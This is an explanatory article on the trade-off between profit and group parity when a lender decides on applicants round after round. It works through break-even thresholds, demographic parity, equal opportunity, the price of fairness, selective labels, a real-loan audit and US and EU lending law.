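# Profit and group parity in sequential decisions: measuring the trade-off over time and under different kinds of bias

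## What are profit and parity when a lender decides round after round?

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people, such as men and women, or a majority and a minority. Much of it looks at one-off decisions, where a model is trained on a fixed set of records and then checked for how its decisions affect each group. Banks, employers and universities, however, mostly decide on one batch of applicants after another, see how the people they accepted turn out, and adjust. They usually want their decisions to be profitable, and they also want, or are legally required, to treat groups comparably. These aims can conflict, and how much they do depends on what is wrong with the data and how many rounds are counted. Lending is researchers' favourite example because anyone can check whether a loan was repaid and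 calculate what it earned or lost.

### One round of lending

Suppose a bank decides on loan applications once a quarter. Each application lists the applicant's salary, credit history and part of the city. A model trained on past loans estimates the applicant's chance of repaying, and a decision rule (also called a policy) uses that estimate to approve or reject the application. Over the following months, the approved borrowers repay or default. The bank adds those outcomes to its records and updates the model before the next quarter. Each of these cycles is a round.

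Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) simulated almost exactly this loop in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*. To train the bank's first model, they gave it the true outcome of every applicant in the first quarter, which few real banks would have. From the second quarter on, the model learned only from loans the bank made. The model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of an applicant's features into a probability.

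*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2020) defines a decision rule as a probability of approval for each combination of features and group. These probabilities are all 0 or 1 if a bank approves everyone above a cutoff and rejects everyone else. Some fall in between if the bank approves some borderline applicants by lottery.

### Profit and the break-even probability

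Write g for what the bank gains on a repaid loan and l for what it loses on a default. Set d = 1 if the bank approves an applicant and d = 0 if it does not; set y = 1 if the applicant would repay and y = 0 if not. The realised profit on that applicant is

d × (y·g − (1 − y)·l),

which comes to g for a repaid loan, −l for a default and nothing at all for a rejection. In the running example g is 0.4 and l is 1 for each unit lent. The gain is the one Lee and colleagues use. Their list of parameters gives no loss, so the 1 is a simplifying assumption, namely that a default wipes out the whole loan. They also argue that realised profit is too narrow a measure, because turning away someone who would have repaid is a cost too, and they add a term for rejected applicants. Outside a simulation nobody can observe that term directly, and realised profit leaves it out.

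Summing over applicants gives the profit of a round, and summing over rounds gives cumulative profit. With Π₁ for the profit of the first round, Π₂ for the second and so on up to round T,

cumulative profit = Π₁ + γ·Π₂ + γ²·Π₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹·Π_T.

The horizon, T, is the number of rounds. The discount factor, γ, sets the weight given to later money. If γ is 1, every round counts equally, and if it is 0.95, each quarter of delay reduces that weight by 5%.

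When it makes its decision the bank has no outcome to go on, only a chance of repayment p. An approval earns g with probability p and loses l with probability 1 − p, so its expected profit is p·g − (1 − p)·l. Collecting the terms in p gives p·(g + l) − l, which is zero or better exactly when

p ≥ l / (g + l).

That ratio is the break-even probability. In the running example it is 1/1.4, or about 0.714. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying earns the bank 0.12 on average, and one with a 60% chance costs it 0.16.

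Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, write the bank's expected return in the same form. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use a more general cutoff that allows rejections to carry costs, and it reduces to l/(g + l) when those costs are zero. In Kilbertus and colleagues' model, the bank earns 1 − c on a repaid loan and loses c on a default, so it breaks even when the probability of repayment is c. Dividing the running example's payoffs by 1.4 puts them in this form, with a gain of 0.286 and a loss of 0.714.

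The cutoff moves a lot with the payoffs. If the bank recovered half of every defaulted loan, l would fall to 0.5 and the break-even probability to 0.556. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses American credit scores and a higher break-even of 82%, which means a default costs about four and a half times what a repaid loan earns, compared with two and a half times in the running example.

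The formula doesn't refer to groups, so a bank that cares only about profit, and whose estimates are right, applies the same threshold of 0.714 to everyone. Approval rates can still differ widely between groups, because a larger share of one group may be above the threshold.

### Two ways to measure parity

An example with ten applicants shows how to measure that difference. Group A is the majority, and group B has had less access to credit. The bank approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 0.714.

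| Applicant | Estimated chance of repayment | Decision | Would repay? | Realised profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | approve | yes | 0.4 |
| A2 | 0.90 | approve | yes | 0.4 |
| A3 | 0.85 | approve | yes | 0.4 |
| A4 | 0.75 | approve | no | −1 |
| A5 | 0.50 | reject | yes | 0 |
| B1 | 0.90 | approve | yes | 0.4 |
| B2 | 0.80 | approve | yes | 0.4 |
| B3 | 0.70 | reject | yes | 0 |
| B4 | 0.60 | reject | yes | 0 |
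| B5 | 0.40 | reject | no | 0 |

The bank makes six loans and five borrowers repay, so its realised profit is 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1.0. Its expected profit, based on its estimates, was 1.21.

It approves four of the five applicants in group A and two of the five in group B. The selection-rate gap is the share of one group approved minus the share of the other, here 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points. (Lee and colleagues subtract the majority's rate from the minority's, which gives −40 percentage points.) Demographic parity holds when the gap is zero.

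Hardt and colleagues proposed a different test, equal opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. Four people in each group would repay. The bank approves three of them in A (75%) and two in B (50%), a gap of 25 percentage points.

The two requirements can require different decisions. If the bank also approves B3, the approval rate among B's repayers rises to 75% and equal opportunity holds, but the selection rates still differ, at 80% for A and 60% for B. If it approves B4 as well, the selection rates match at 80%. Every repayer in B then has a loan but only three of the four in A do, so equal opportunity fails again, this time to A's disadvantage. Both B3 and B4 are below break-even, so by its own estimates the bank loses an average of 0.02 by approving B3 and a further 0.16 by approving B4.

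Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. A bank could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect rule, one that lends to exactly the people who would repay. Equal opportunity always allows that rule, but it relies on the record of who repays, which Hardt and colleagues warn may be unreliable or biased.

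Neither test depends on how much credit a group gets, so a bank that lends to nobody passes both. Valdrighi and colleagues show this by treating rejection as a cost to applicants. If every rejection costs the same, equalising the average cost between groups amounts to demographic parity. If only rejecting applicants who would repay counts as a cost, the result is close to equal opportunity. They call the aim of equalising costs egalitarian and compare it with a Rawlsian aim (after the philosopher John Rawls), which is to lower the cost to whichever group is worse off. In the table, turning away A3 and A4 would close the selection-rate gap without helping anyone in group B, which is an improvement on the egalitarian measure but not on the Rawlsian one.

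### Outcomes the bank never sees

The bank never learns that B3 and B4 would have repaid. It has outcomes for six applicants and none for the other four. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe the same situation in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant turns up for the hearing only if the judge released the defendant. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because which cases these are depends on earlier decisions. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for testing a replacement system come from the system it would replace. The bank can compute the selection-rate gap from its own files, but it cannot check equal opportunity, because it does not know which rejected applicants would have repaid. The missing outcomes can also hurt later profit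 and parity, because the next model trains on data that include nobody like B3.

The obvious way to fill in the missing outcomes is exploration, which means approving some applicants whom the current model would reject or is unsure about, to learn whether they repay. This costs money up front. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying loses the bank 0.3 on average, and the bank recovers that loss only if the information changes enough later decisions. Exploration also tends to involve chance, and Lee and colleagues point out that two people with similar features may then get different answers, which could breach European non-discrimination law.

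### Kinds of bias in the data

One group may look like a worse risk than another because its members are less likely to repay or because the bank's records misrepresent them. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, built a generator of artificial data that models these two causes separately, and Lee and colleagues used it for their simulated bank. An applicant's true circumstances, plus some noise, determine whether the applicant would repay. A separate step then generates the bank's records from the circumstances and the outcome.

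Historical bias affects people's actual circumstances. If women earn less than men because of long-standing barriers, they have less money to repay loans, so their true chance of repayment is lower, even if the bank's records are accurate.

Measurement bias arises when the bank records data, and it can affect outcomes or features. For outcomes, Baumann and colleagues give the example of clerks who are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. If a man and a woman both pay late, the clerks might record his loan as repaid and hers as a default. For features, the bank might want to know an applicant's resources but use payslip income as a proxy. If people in one group earn more of their money from casual work, payslip income understates their resources.

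Under-representation, or representation bias, means that the file holds too few people from a group, perhaps because the bank seldom lent to them. Baumann and colleagues distinguish two cases. If people are missing at random, the thin data do not create a disparity on their own, though they may worsen an existing one. If the few who remain are unrepresentative (only the poorest members of the group, say), that alone may create a disparity. An omitted variable is a relevant fact that the file lacks. Without salaries, for instance, a model may rely on neighbourhood, which differs between groups, and so use group membership as a proxy for income. Such an omission, too, mostly amplifies other biases.

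Historical bias and measurement bias are hard to tell apart. Suppose the files show 80% of group A's borrowers repaying and 60% of group B's. If the cause is historical, the figures are true, and a typical applicant from B would cost the bank 0.16. If the clerks produced the whole difference and B's borrowers really repay at 80%, the bank forgoes 0.12 every time it turns such an applicant away. The files look the same in both cases. Baumann and colleagues found that the two biases leave very similar patterns in the observable data but call for different remedies. Calling a real income gap a bias also assumes that the groups would have been equal under fair treatment, and that assumption is not a statistical one.

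### What changes when the rounds repeat

Everything so far could happen in a single quarter. Repetition changes the problem in three ways, and the most immediate is that the lender's decisions determine which data it gets. If its estimate for group B is too low, it rejects applicants from that group and never observes the outcomes that could correct the estimate. Zhang and Liu (2020), in *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*, distinguish problems of this sort, where the population stays the same and the lender has to learn a good rule from partial information, from problems where the population responds to the decisions.

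Lending decisions can also change the applicants. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. The expected change in score has the same form as the bank's expected profit, so it has its own break-even point. If repayment adds 50 points and default takes away 100, a borrower's score rises on average when the chance of repayment is above 0.667, which is slightly below the bank's break-even point of 0.714. A loan to an applicant at 0.69 would therefore raise the applicant's score on average but lose the bank money. With different numbers, the bank could just as easily profit from loans that lower the borrower's score on average. Valdrighi and colleagues add that people choose a rule using old data, but the rule is then applied to a population it has changed.

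Profit is easy to add up over time given a horizon and discount factor, but the choice of these can determine whether exploration appears profitable. Suppose exploration loses the bank 3 units in the first quarter and earns it 1 extra unit in each later quarter. Without discounting, the bank is 1 unit behind after three quarters and 6 units ahead after ten, under the same lending policy. Parity is harder to add up because gaps in opposite directions can cancel. If group A's approval rate is 20 points higher this quarter and group B's is 20 points higher next quarter, the average gap is zero, although the bank approved the two groups at unequal rates in both quarters.

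## What does parity cost in a single round?

The cost of parity is easiest to see in a single quarter, with a bank that knows every applicant's true chance of repayment. Even this bank usually has to give up some profit to approve two groups at the same rate. Real banks have only estimates, and errors in those estimates add further costs.

### From one threshold to two

With no parity requirement, the bank uses the break-even probability, l/(g + l), as the threshold for everyone. Assuming it has enough money to lend, its decision on one applicant doesn't affect what it earns from the others, so under any other rule it would make loans that lose money on average or refuse loans that would make money.

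Demographic parity ties the applicants together, because each approval now changes a group's approval rate. Let N_A and N_B be the numbers of applicants in the two groups and S_A and S_B the numbers approved. The bank wants the highest profit for which S_A/N_A = S_B/N_B. The standard method is to put a price on the gap, known as a Lagrange multiplier. If group A has the higher approval rate and μ is the price, the bank maximises

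profit − μ·(S_A/N_A − S_B/N_B),

and the right μ is the one at which the gap closes.

One more approval in A widens the gap by 1/N_A, so it carries a charge of μ/N_A. One more approval in B narrows the gap by 1/N_B and earns a bonus of μ/N_B. The bank should now approve an applicant when

p ≥ (l + μ/N_A) / (g + l) in group A,

p ≥ (l − μ/N_B) / (g + l) in group B.

The threshold goes up for A and down for B. The charge and the bonus are only a way of finding the best rule, so nobody pays them, and their totals cancel once the approval rates are equal. The threshold moves further in the smaller group because each approval changes that group's rate by more. If B has a fifth as many applicants as A, the bonus is five times the charge.

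Suppose the bank's applicants fall into three bands, with 100 people in each group.

| Chance of repayment | Expected profit per loan | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | 20 | 50 |

With a single threshold of 0.714, the bank lends to the top two bands. It approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. It earns 14.5 from A and 6.7 from B, for a total of 21.2.

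The cheapest way to reach parity is to reject the 30 group A applicants in the middle band. This costs 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 and leaves a profit of 19.7, about 7% below the maximum. Both groups then have an approval rate of 50%. Any charge between 0.05 and 0.16 produces this result. A charge of 0.10 puts the thresholds at 0.786 for A and 0.643 for B. The lower threshold for B adds no approvals, because no one in B has a chance of repayment between 0.643 and 0.714.

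### Levelling down and levelling up

The bank could also reach parity by raising B's approval rate to 80%. It would have to approve 30 of the 50 applicants in B's lowest band, at a cost of 30 × 0.16 = 4.8. Profit would fall to 16.4, which is 23% below the maximum.

Levelling down closes a gap by taking something away from the better-off group, and levelling up closes it by giving something to the worse-off group. In this example, levelling down costs the bank 1.5 and does not benefit group B. The same 50 people in B have loans as before, while 30 people in A lose theirs, of whom 22 or 23 would have repaid. Levelling up has mixed effects on group B. It gives loans to 30 more people in B, of whom about 18 repay and 12 default. With the score changes assumed earlier (+50 points for a repayment, −100 for a default), the credit scores of these 30 people fall by an average of 10 points.

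Whether it is cheaper to raise B's approval rate or lower A's depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on the loans. Suppose group B has only 20 applicants, spread over the bands in the same proportions. Raising its approval rate to 80% then takes only six extra loans and costs 0.96, less than the 1.5 it costs to bring A down. With these bands, a bank seeking the cheapest parity raises B's rate if B is less than about 31% of the size of A, and lowers A's rate otherwise. A parity requirement may therefore bring extra loans to a small minority when it would bring none to a larger one.

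A bank that wants to avoid levelling down can change its fairness aim. Valdrighi and colleagues compare banks that put increasing weight on fairness relative to profit. Under a Rawlsian aim, which considers only the worse-off group, more weight on fairness never lowers either group's approval rate. Under an egalitarian aim, which is to equalise the groups, it may lower the advantaged group's rate. In the example with two groups of 100, suppose the bank would pay up to 0.10 for each percentage point of improvement. Under the egalitarian aim, it levels down, because that costs 0.05 a point. Under the Rawlsian aim, only new approvals in B count as improvement, and those cost 0.16 a point, so the bank does nothing. No additional applicants in B get loans in either case, although the egalitarian bank achieves perfect parity.

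### How high can the price go?

The price of fairness is the share of profit that the requirement costs when the bank meets it in the cheapest way:

price of fairness = 1 − (highest profit under the requirement) / (highest profit without it).

In the example, demographic parity costs 1.5/21.2, or about 7%, of profit. The cost would be 23% only if the requirement also ruled out levelling down.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, ask how high the price of fairness can be in the worst case. They define fairness by credit scores rather than approval rates. A policy is fair if the groups' mean scores after the round differ by at most a tolerance, α. Scores respond to loans as in the model of Liu and colleagues, and a rejected applicant's score does not change. A bank that lends to nobody may therefore fail the requirement, because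 it leaves the starting gap in place. For some populations, no policy can meet it.

Jabbari and Wang sort applicants by whether a loan is likely to make money for the bank and whether it is likely to raise the borrower's score. In the running example, their "investment candidates" are the applicants between the two break-even points (0.667 for the score and 0.714 for profit). Lending to them raises their scores on average but loses the bank a little money. Jabbari and Wang assume that no profitable loan tends to lower the borrower's score. Under their assumptions, the most profitable policy again has one threshold for everyone, and if any fair policy exists, the most profitable fair one has a threshold for each group.

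They then prove that the price can get close to 1, so fairness can cost nearly all the profit. In the population they construct, the two groups are the same size and start with almost equal scores. Everyone in A is certain to repay, while everyone in B has exactly the break-even chance of repaying, so the bank expects to earn nothing from B. Without the parity constraint, the bank lends to all of A, which raises A's mean score. Lending to B hardly changes B's mean, because the score gains from repayments and the score losses from defaults almost cancel. To keep the means close, the bank therefore has to refuse most of the borrowers in A. With the payoffs in the proof (a gain of 1 on a repaid loan and a loss of 1.1 on a default), however, the price levels off at about 0.95 as the tolerance shrinks. It approaches 1 if the loss is closer to the gain.

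Those groups have similar scores but very different chances of repayment, so a large loss of profit may not be surprising. Jabbari and Wang's next result covers groups that are nearly alike. Suppose 99% of each group has almost no chance of repaying, while the remaining 1% of A is certain to repay and the remaining 1% of B has an even chance. All the bank's profit comes from the 1% of A, so the requirement can again cost the bank nearly all of it.

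This result applies only to policies that never lend where the bank expects both a loss and a falling score, and only when the tolerance is well below the difference between the groups. Lending to 1% of A can raise A's mean score by at most a hundredth of what one repaid loan adds to a score, so a bank with a tolerance that large could lend to all its good borrowers and still satisfy parity. The profit at stake is also small. Out of 10,000 applicants, half of them in A, only 50 are worth lending to, so a price near 1 means giving up at most 50 units of profit.

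The high price is also specific to this requirement. Demographic parity would cost nothing in the first population, where the bank can lend to everyone in B at break-even, and about 5% in the second. Jabbari and Wang give conditions that keep the price of their own requirement away from 100%. Roughly, B must offer enough profitable lending, and loans to B must raise its mean score enough to close the starting gap. Even at best, they guarantee only a price of at most about 88%. Their results for many rounds, in which scores keep changing, are much more favourable.

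### The Pareto frontier

A bank can enforce parity partially. In the example, it can turn away some of A's middle band and lend to the rest.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap (points) | Profit | Loss of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 80% | 50% | 30 | 21.2 | none |
| Partial levelling down | 60% | 50% | 10 | 20.2 | 5% |
| Full levelling down | 50% | 50% | 0 | 19.7 | 7% |
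| Levelling up | 80% | 80% | 0 | 16.4 | 23% |

The first three rules are on the Pareto frontier for profit and the selection-rate gap, because the bank cannot improve either without worsening the other. Levelling up is not on the frontier, because levelling down reaches the same gap with more profit. If the bank measured fairness by the approval rate of the worse-off group, levelling up would be on the frontier and the two levelling-down rules would no longer be.

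Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, work out the general form of the frontier. They allow any rule based on applicants' recorded features, including rules that use group membership or randomization. They measure fairness by comparing each group's average benefit from the decisions. This measure amounts to demographic parity when every approved applicant benefits equally. They prove that every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to the chance of repayment within each group, and that the thresholds may differ between groups.

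Under demographic parity, suppose the bank approves someone in B with a 0.6 chance of repaying and rejects someone else in B with a 0.75 chance. Swapping them would raise expected profit by 0.21 without changing B's approval rate, so the rule is not on the frontier. When no such swaps are left, the bank approves everyone in B above some cutoff and nobody below it.

The argument changes if approval can hurt people. Wilms and Heitz consider a case where approval is worth +1 to someone who succeeds and −1 to someone who fails, as with a medical treatment that saves the sick and harms the healthy. An applicant with a chance p of success then benefits by 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below 0.5. The decision-maker gains 1 from a success and loses 0.5 from a failure, so it breaks even when p is 0.33. Along most of the frontier in this example, the decision-maker applies an upper-bound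 threshold to the better-off group, approving people below the cutoff and rejecting those above it.

Levelling down can lead the decision-maker to reject the best candidates. To equalise the groups, it has to reduce the average benefit in the better-off group, and it does so in the way that loses the least profit. It first approves people who will probably fail. Approving someone with a 5% chance of success lowers the group's total benefit by 0.9 and profit by 0.425. Once it has approved everyone in the group, it can lower the benefit further only by rejecting people. Rejecting someone with a 95% chance lowers benefit by 0.9 and profit by 0.925, or about one unit of profit per unit of benefit. Rejecting someone with a 60% chance lowers benefit by only 0.2 and profit by 0.4, or two units of profit per unit of benefit. Rejecting the best candidates therefore loses the least profit for a given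 reduction in benefit. None of this can happen when the measure is the selection rate, because every rejection then counts the same and the bank starts by rejecting its least profitable loans.

The bank can find the frontier knowing only how the chances of repayment are distributed in each group. It needs predictions for individuals only when it lends. To find the frontier, it can try many pairs of thresholds and keep those that no other pair beats. Wilms and Heitz tried about four million pairs in their artificial example. The theorem covers one fairness measure at a time, so it doesn't apply to a bank that has to equalise approval rates both among repayers and among defaulters.

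### An early estimate from credit scores

In 2016 Hardt and colleagues estimated what several requirements would cost a hypothetical US lender with the 82% break-even point mentioned earlier. They used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and divided people into Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic groups. They counted a person as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

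| Requirement | Share of maximum profit | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Same score cutoff for every group | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 7.2% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 30.2% |

Even using the same score cutoff for everyone reduces profit slightly, because a given score corresponded to different default rates in different groups. The most profitable lender sets each group's cutoff at the score where 82% of people in that group with that score avoid default, so the required chance of repayment is the same for everyone. Equalised odds requires groups to have equal approval rates, both among people who would repay and among people who would default. It costs more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default better for white people than for others, and the lender can no longer profit from that difference.

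These profits are hypothetical. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account, which is much more common than a default on a new loan. At a score of 620, the usual cutoff for good loan terms, the default rate was 18% for any account and about 2% for new loans. Demographic parity also doesn't always cost so much more than equal opportunity. In the example with three bands, equal opportunity costs 6.9% and demographic parity 7.1%, because the bank rejects almost the same people to meet either requirement.

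### Profit by group on real loans

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large American online platform made in 2019. Software sets the platform's approvals and interest rates without using race or gender. Lenders may not collect those details for such loans, so the platform estimated gender from borrowers' names and race from their names and locations. For each group, the researchers pooled the money lent and the monthly repayments and calculated an annual rate of return.

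The test is based on an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender charges each borrower according to risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. A group whose loans earn more has probably paid too much for its level of risk. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, compared with 7.7% for Black borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. By this test, Black borrowers and men got relatively good terms for their risk.

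Error in the platform's estimates of risk explains these gaps better than the lender's caution or borrowers' shopping around. The platform did not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same variables. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers default and slightly overestimated how often women do. The platform's prices showed the same pattern, since at any given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. A cautious lender might accept lower returns on safer loans, but that doesn't explain the gaps, because Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups and the platform aimed for higher returns from them. The gaps also remained when the researchers simulated borrowers who took the first loan on offer without shopping around.

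Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected these errors but hardly changed how well it ranked borrowers overall. The chance that it rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer rose from 66.5% to 66.7%. The more accurate predictions would remove the gap in profits, but they would also lower the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raise Black borrowers' interest rates by an average of 0.8 points. The approval rate for women would rise by 1.5 points.

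The cost of parity depends on marginal applicants, the people close to the cutoff whom the bank would add or drop, and the audit does not measure it. Average profit can be a poor guide to these applicants. In the example with three bands and a single threshold, the last applicants approved in each group have the same 0.75 chance of repaying and earn the bank the same 0.05. But the bank earns 0.18 on the average loan to A and 0.13 on the average loan to B, because more of A's borrowers are far above the cutoff. The lower average for B could be mistaken for a softer standard, a problem economists call inframarginality.

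Coots and colleagues argue that it matters less when interest rates vary with risk. If the lender prices every loan to earn the same expected return, average and marginal borrowers are equally profitable. That requires a competitive market and a lender that doesn't demand extra return for risk, but this platform did demand it. The argument doesn't apply to fixed payoffs like those in the running example.

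Averages can also hide losses. If the bank levels up, its 80 loans to group B still earn 1.9 in total, so lending to B looks profitable even though the 30 extra loans lose an average of 0.16 each. The test also misses some discrimination. Coots and colleagues note that a lender could turn away minority applicants at random, offer the rest fair terms and still pass. Campaigners sometimes cite potential revenue instead. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, quotes an estimate that American financial institutions would take in $2 billion more a year if they gave Black customers the same access to financial products as white customers. That figure doesn't subtract any losses on the extra loans, so it doesn't show whether they would be profitable.

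### May lenders use different thresholds?

In the United States, a lender generally may not set different cutoffs by race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids disparate treatment, which means basing a lending decision on a protected characteristic. Coots and colleagues conclude that the Act also rules out their corrected risk model, even though it is more accurate for each group.

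Until July 2026, the regulation under the act also covered disparate impact. A lender could break the law with a rule that ignored race and sex if the rule hurt one group more and the lender could not justify it, usually by showing a link to creditworthiness. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, dates this "effects test" to 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, removed the test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that took effect on July 21. According to a summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency also declared that there is no disparate-impact liability under the act. The accounting firm KPMG points out that the ban on disparate treatment remains.

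The same rule narrows special purpose credit programmes, the main legal way for a lender to openly favour a disadvantaged group. These programmes let lenders offer credit to groups that have trouble getting it, but the CFPB no longer lets creditors use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor describes the changes as applying to programmes run by for-profit organisations.

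Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair-housing groups and two consulting firms filed the first in Washington in May 2026, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on October 29, Rouzer reports. Lenders have to follow the new rule unless a court sets it aside. The rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers home loans. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015.

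A ban on using group membership doesn't necessarily prevent group-specific thresholds. Wilms and Heitz tested an existing algorithm that searches for good compromises between accuracy and equal selection rates on American census data. The algorithm had no access to group membership, but when it had to reduce the gap in selection rates, it produced something close to a separate threshold for each group, apparently by using other features correlated with membership. They call this a single anecdotal observation, but it raises the question of whether a court should treat such a model as ignoring group membership or as using it.

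European Union law also forbids open differences of this kind. Directives from 2000 and 2004 prohibit direct discrimination by ethnic origin and by sex in access to goods and services, which include loans. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on statistical grounds. Unlike the revised American regulation, the directives also cover indirect discrimination. A lender whose neutral cutoff puts one group at a particular disadvantage must show that the cutoff is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directives let member states adopt measures to make up for past disadvantage, but they don't give a bank a general right to set cutoffs by group.

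## Why can learning only from approved applicants hurt both profit and parity?

The bank with three bands of applicants knew everyone's chance of repayment. Suppose it now believes that people in group B's middle band repay with probability 0.65, when the true probability is 0.75. At 0.65, a loan would lose 0.09 on average, so the bank rejects all 30 applicants in that band and thinks it has avoided a loss of 2.7. In fact, each loan would have earned 0.05 on average, so the bank has given up a profit of 30 × 0.05 = 1.5.

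Next quarter, 30 similar people apply. The bank has no new outcomes to change its estimate, so it rejects them too. It loses another 1.5 units, and the selection-rate gap stays at 60 percentage points instead of 30. After ten years, the bank has lost 60 units, about as much as it earns in three quarters, and there is no sign of a mistake in its records.

Lending corrects the opposite error. If the bank estimated a band's repayment rate at 0.75 when the true rate was 0.65, it would lend, about 35% of the borrowers would default, and its estimate would fall. A bank that learns only from its own loans therefore tends to correct its overestimates of repayment but not its underestimates.

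| Bank's estimates and rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap (points) | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates, one threshold | 80% | 50% | 30 | 21.2 |
| B's middle band put at 0.65, one threshold | 80% | 20% | 60 | 19.7 |
| The same error, with demographic parity | 50% | 50% | 0 | 19.7 |

As the last row shows, a parity requirement can break the loop by accident. Given its mistaken estimates, the bank's cheapest way to equalise approval rates is to reject A's middle band and approve B's. It expects this to cut profit by 21%, from 19.7 to 15.5, but actual profit doesn't change. The bank also gains 30 borrowers a quarter from B's middle band, and their repayments will move its estimate for that band towards 0.75. It could then drop the requirement and earn 21.2. With a larger error, such as an estimate of 0.5 for both of B's lower bands, the cheapest way to reach parity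 would be to reject all but 20 people in A. Profit would fall to 10.4, and the bank would still have no outcomes from B's middle band to learn from.

### How a lending rule shapes its own data

Kilbertus and colleagues describe the problem in general terms. Let x stand for an applicant's features, z for the applicant's group and π(x, z) for the probability that the bank approves. The utility of a rule is its expected profit per applicant:

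u(π) = average over all applicants of π(x, z) × (P(repay | x, z) − c),

where c is the break-even probability. The average covers everyone who applies, but the bank's records of outcomes follow a different distribution, which Kilbertus and colleagues call the distribution induced by its earlier rule, π₀:

frequency of (x, z, y) in the records ∝ P(y | x, z) × π₀(x, z) × P(x, z).

The records include only half the applicants of a type that π₀ approves half the time, and none of a type it always rejects. In the example, 70.5% of group B's applicants would repay, but the mistaken bank lends only to B's top band, so B's repayment rate in its records is 90%.

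The factor P(y | x, z) is the same as in the population, so the records are accurate for any type of applicant that appears in them. This requires that the earlier decisions depended only on the recorded features. If loan officers also used their impressions from interviews, the borrowers on file might be more likely to repay than rejected applicants with the same features. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the decisions used no such unrecorded information.

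To include fairness, they subtract a penalty from utility:

v(π) = u(π) − (λ/2) × (b_A(π) − b_B(π))².

Here b_A and b_B are the groups' average benefits, which for demographic parity are their approval rates, and λ is the weight on fairness. Because the gap is squared, closing the last few points brings little reward. In the running example, with profit measured per applicant and correct estimates, the bank stops at a gap of 10 points when λ is 0.25 and at 1 point when λ is 2.5. A penalty on the equal-opportunity gap would need the missing outcomes, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows analytically that naive workarounds do not guarantee fairness.

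### Why thresholds fail to correct themselves

A model can score as well as possible on the data that the first rule gathers and still produce a threshold rule that is worse than the best one. Kilbertus and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that such a model exists if the population contains people who are worth lending to on average but fall below break-even in the gathered data. In the proof, these are people whom the first rule rejects outright, such as B's middle band.

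This is because a model's score on those data depends only on how it treats the people in them. A model that rejects B's middle band scores exactly the same as one that approves it, and more data of the same kind won't break the tie. Under the proposition, the bank could still pick the better model by luck.

Their next result covers a bank that keeps updating its rule. An update is "non-exploring" if it approves nobody whom the previous rule would have rejected. Suppose the bank starts with a rule that is too strict, and each update has at most a 0.1% chance of exploring. After 40 updates, the probability that the bank still lacks the best rule is more than 96%. In the extreme case, all the bank's borrowers repay. Some learning methods change a rule only when it makes mistakes on the training data. A bank using one of these methods would see no mistakes, so its rule would stay too strict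 permanently.

That case is narrow, because few real lenders have no defaults. Many also use a model that fits a single curve to all applicants, which gives them an estimate even for people they have never approved, though that estimate may be badly wrong. The doctoral thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) describes a test of this with the American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used. A simulated new bank needs a 70% chance of repayment to break even, and 80% of its applicants are white and 20% black. It first lends to applicants above some score cutoff, fits a logistic regression to the outcomes, and then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 70%.

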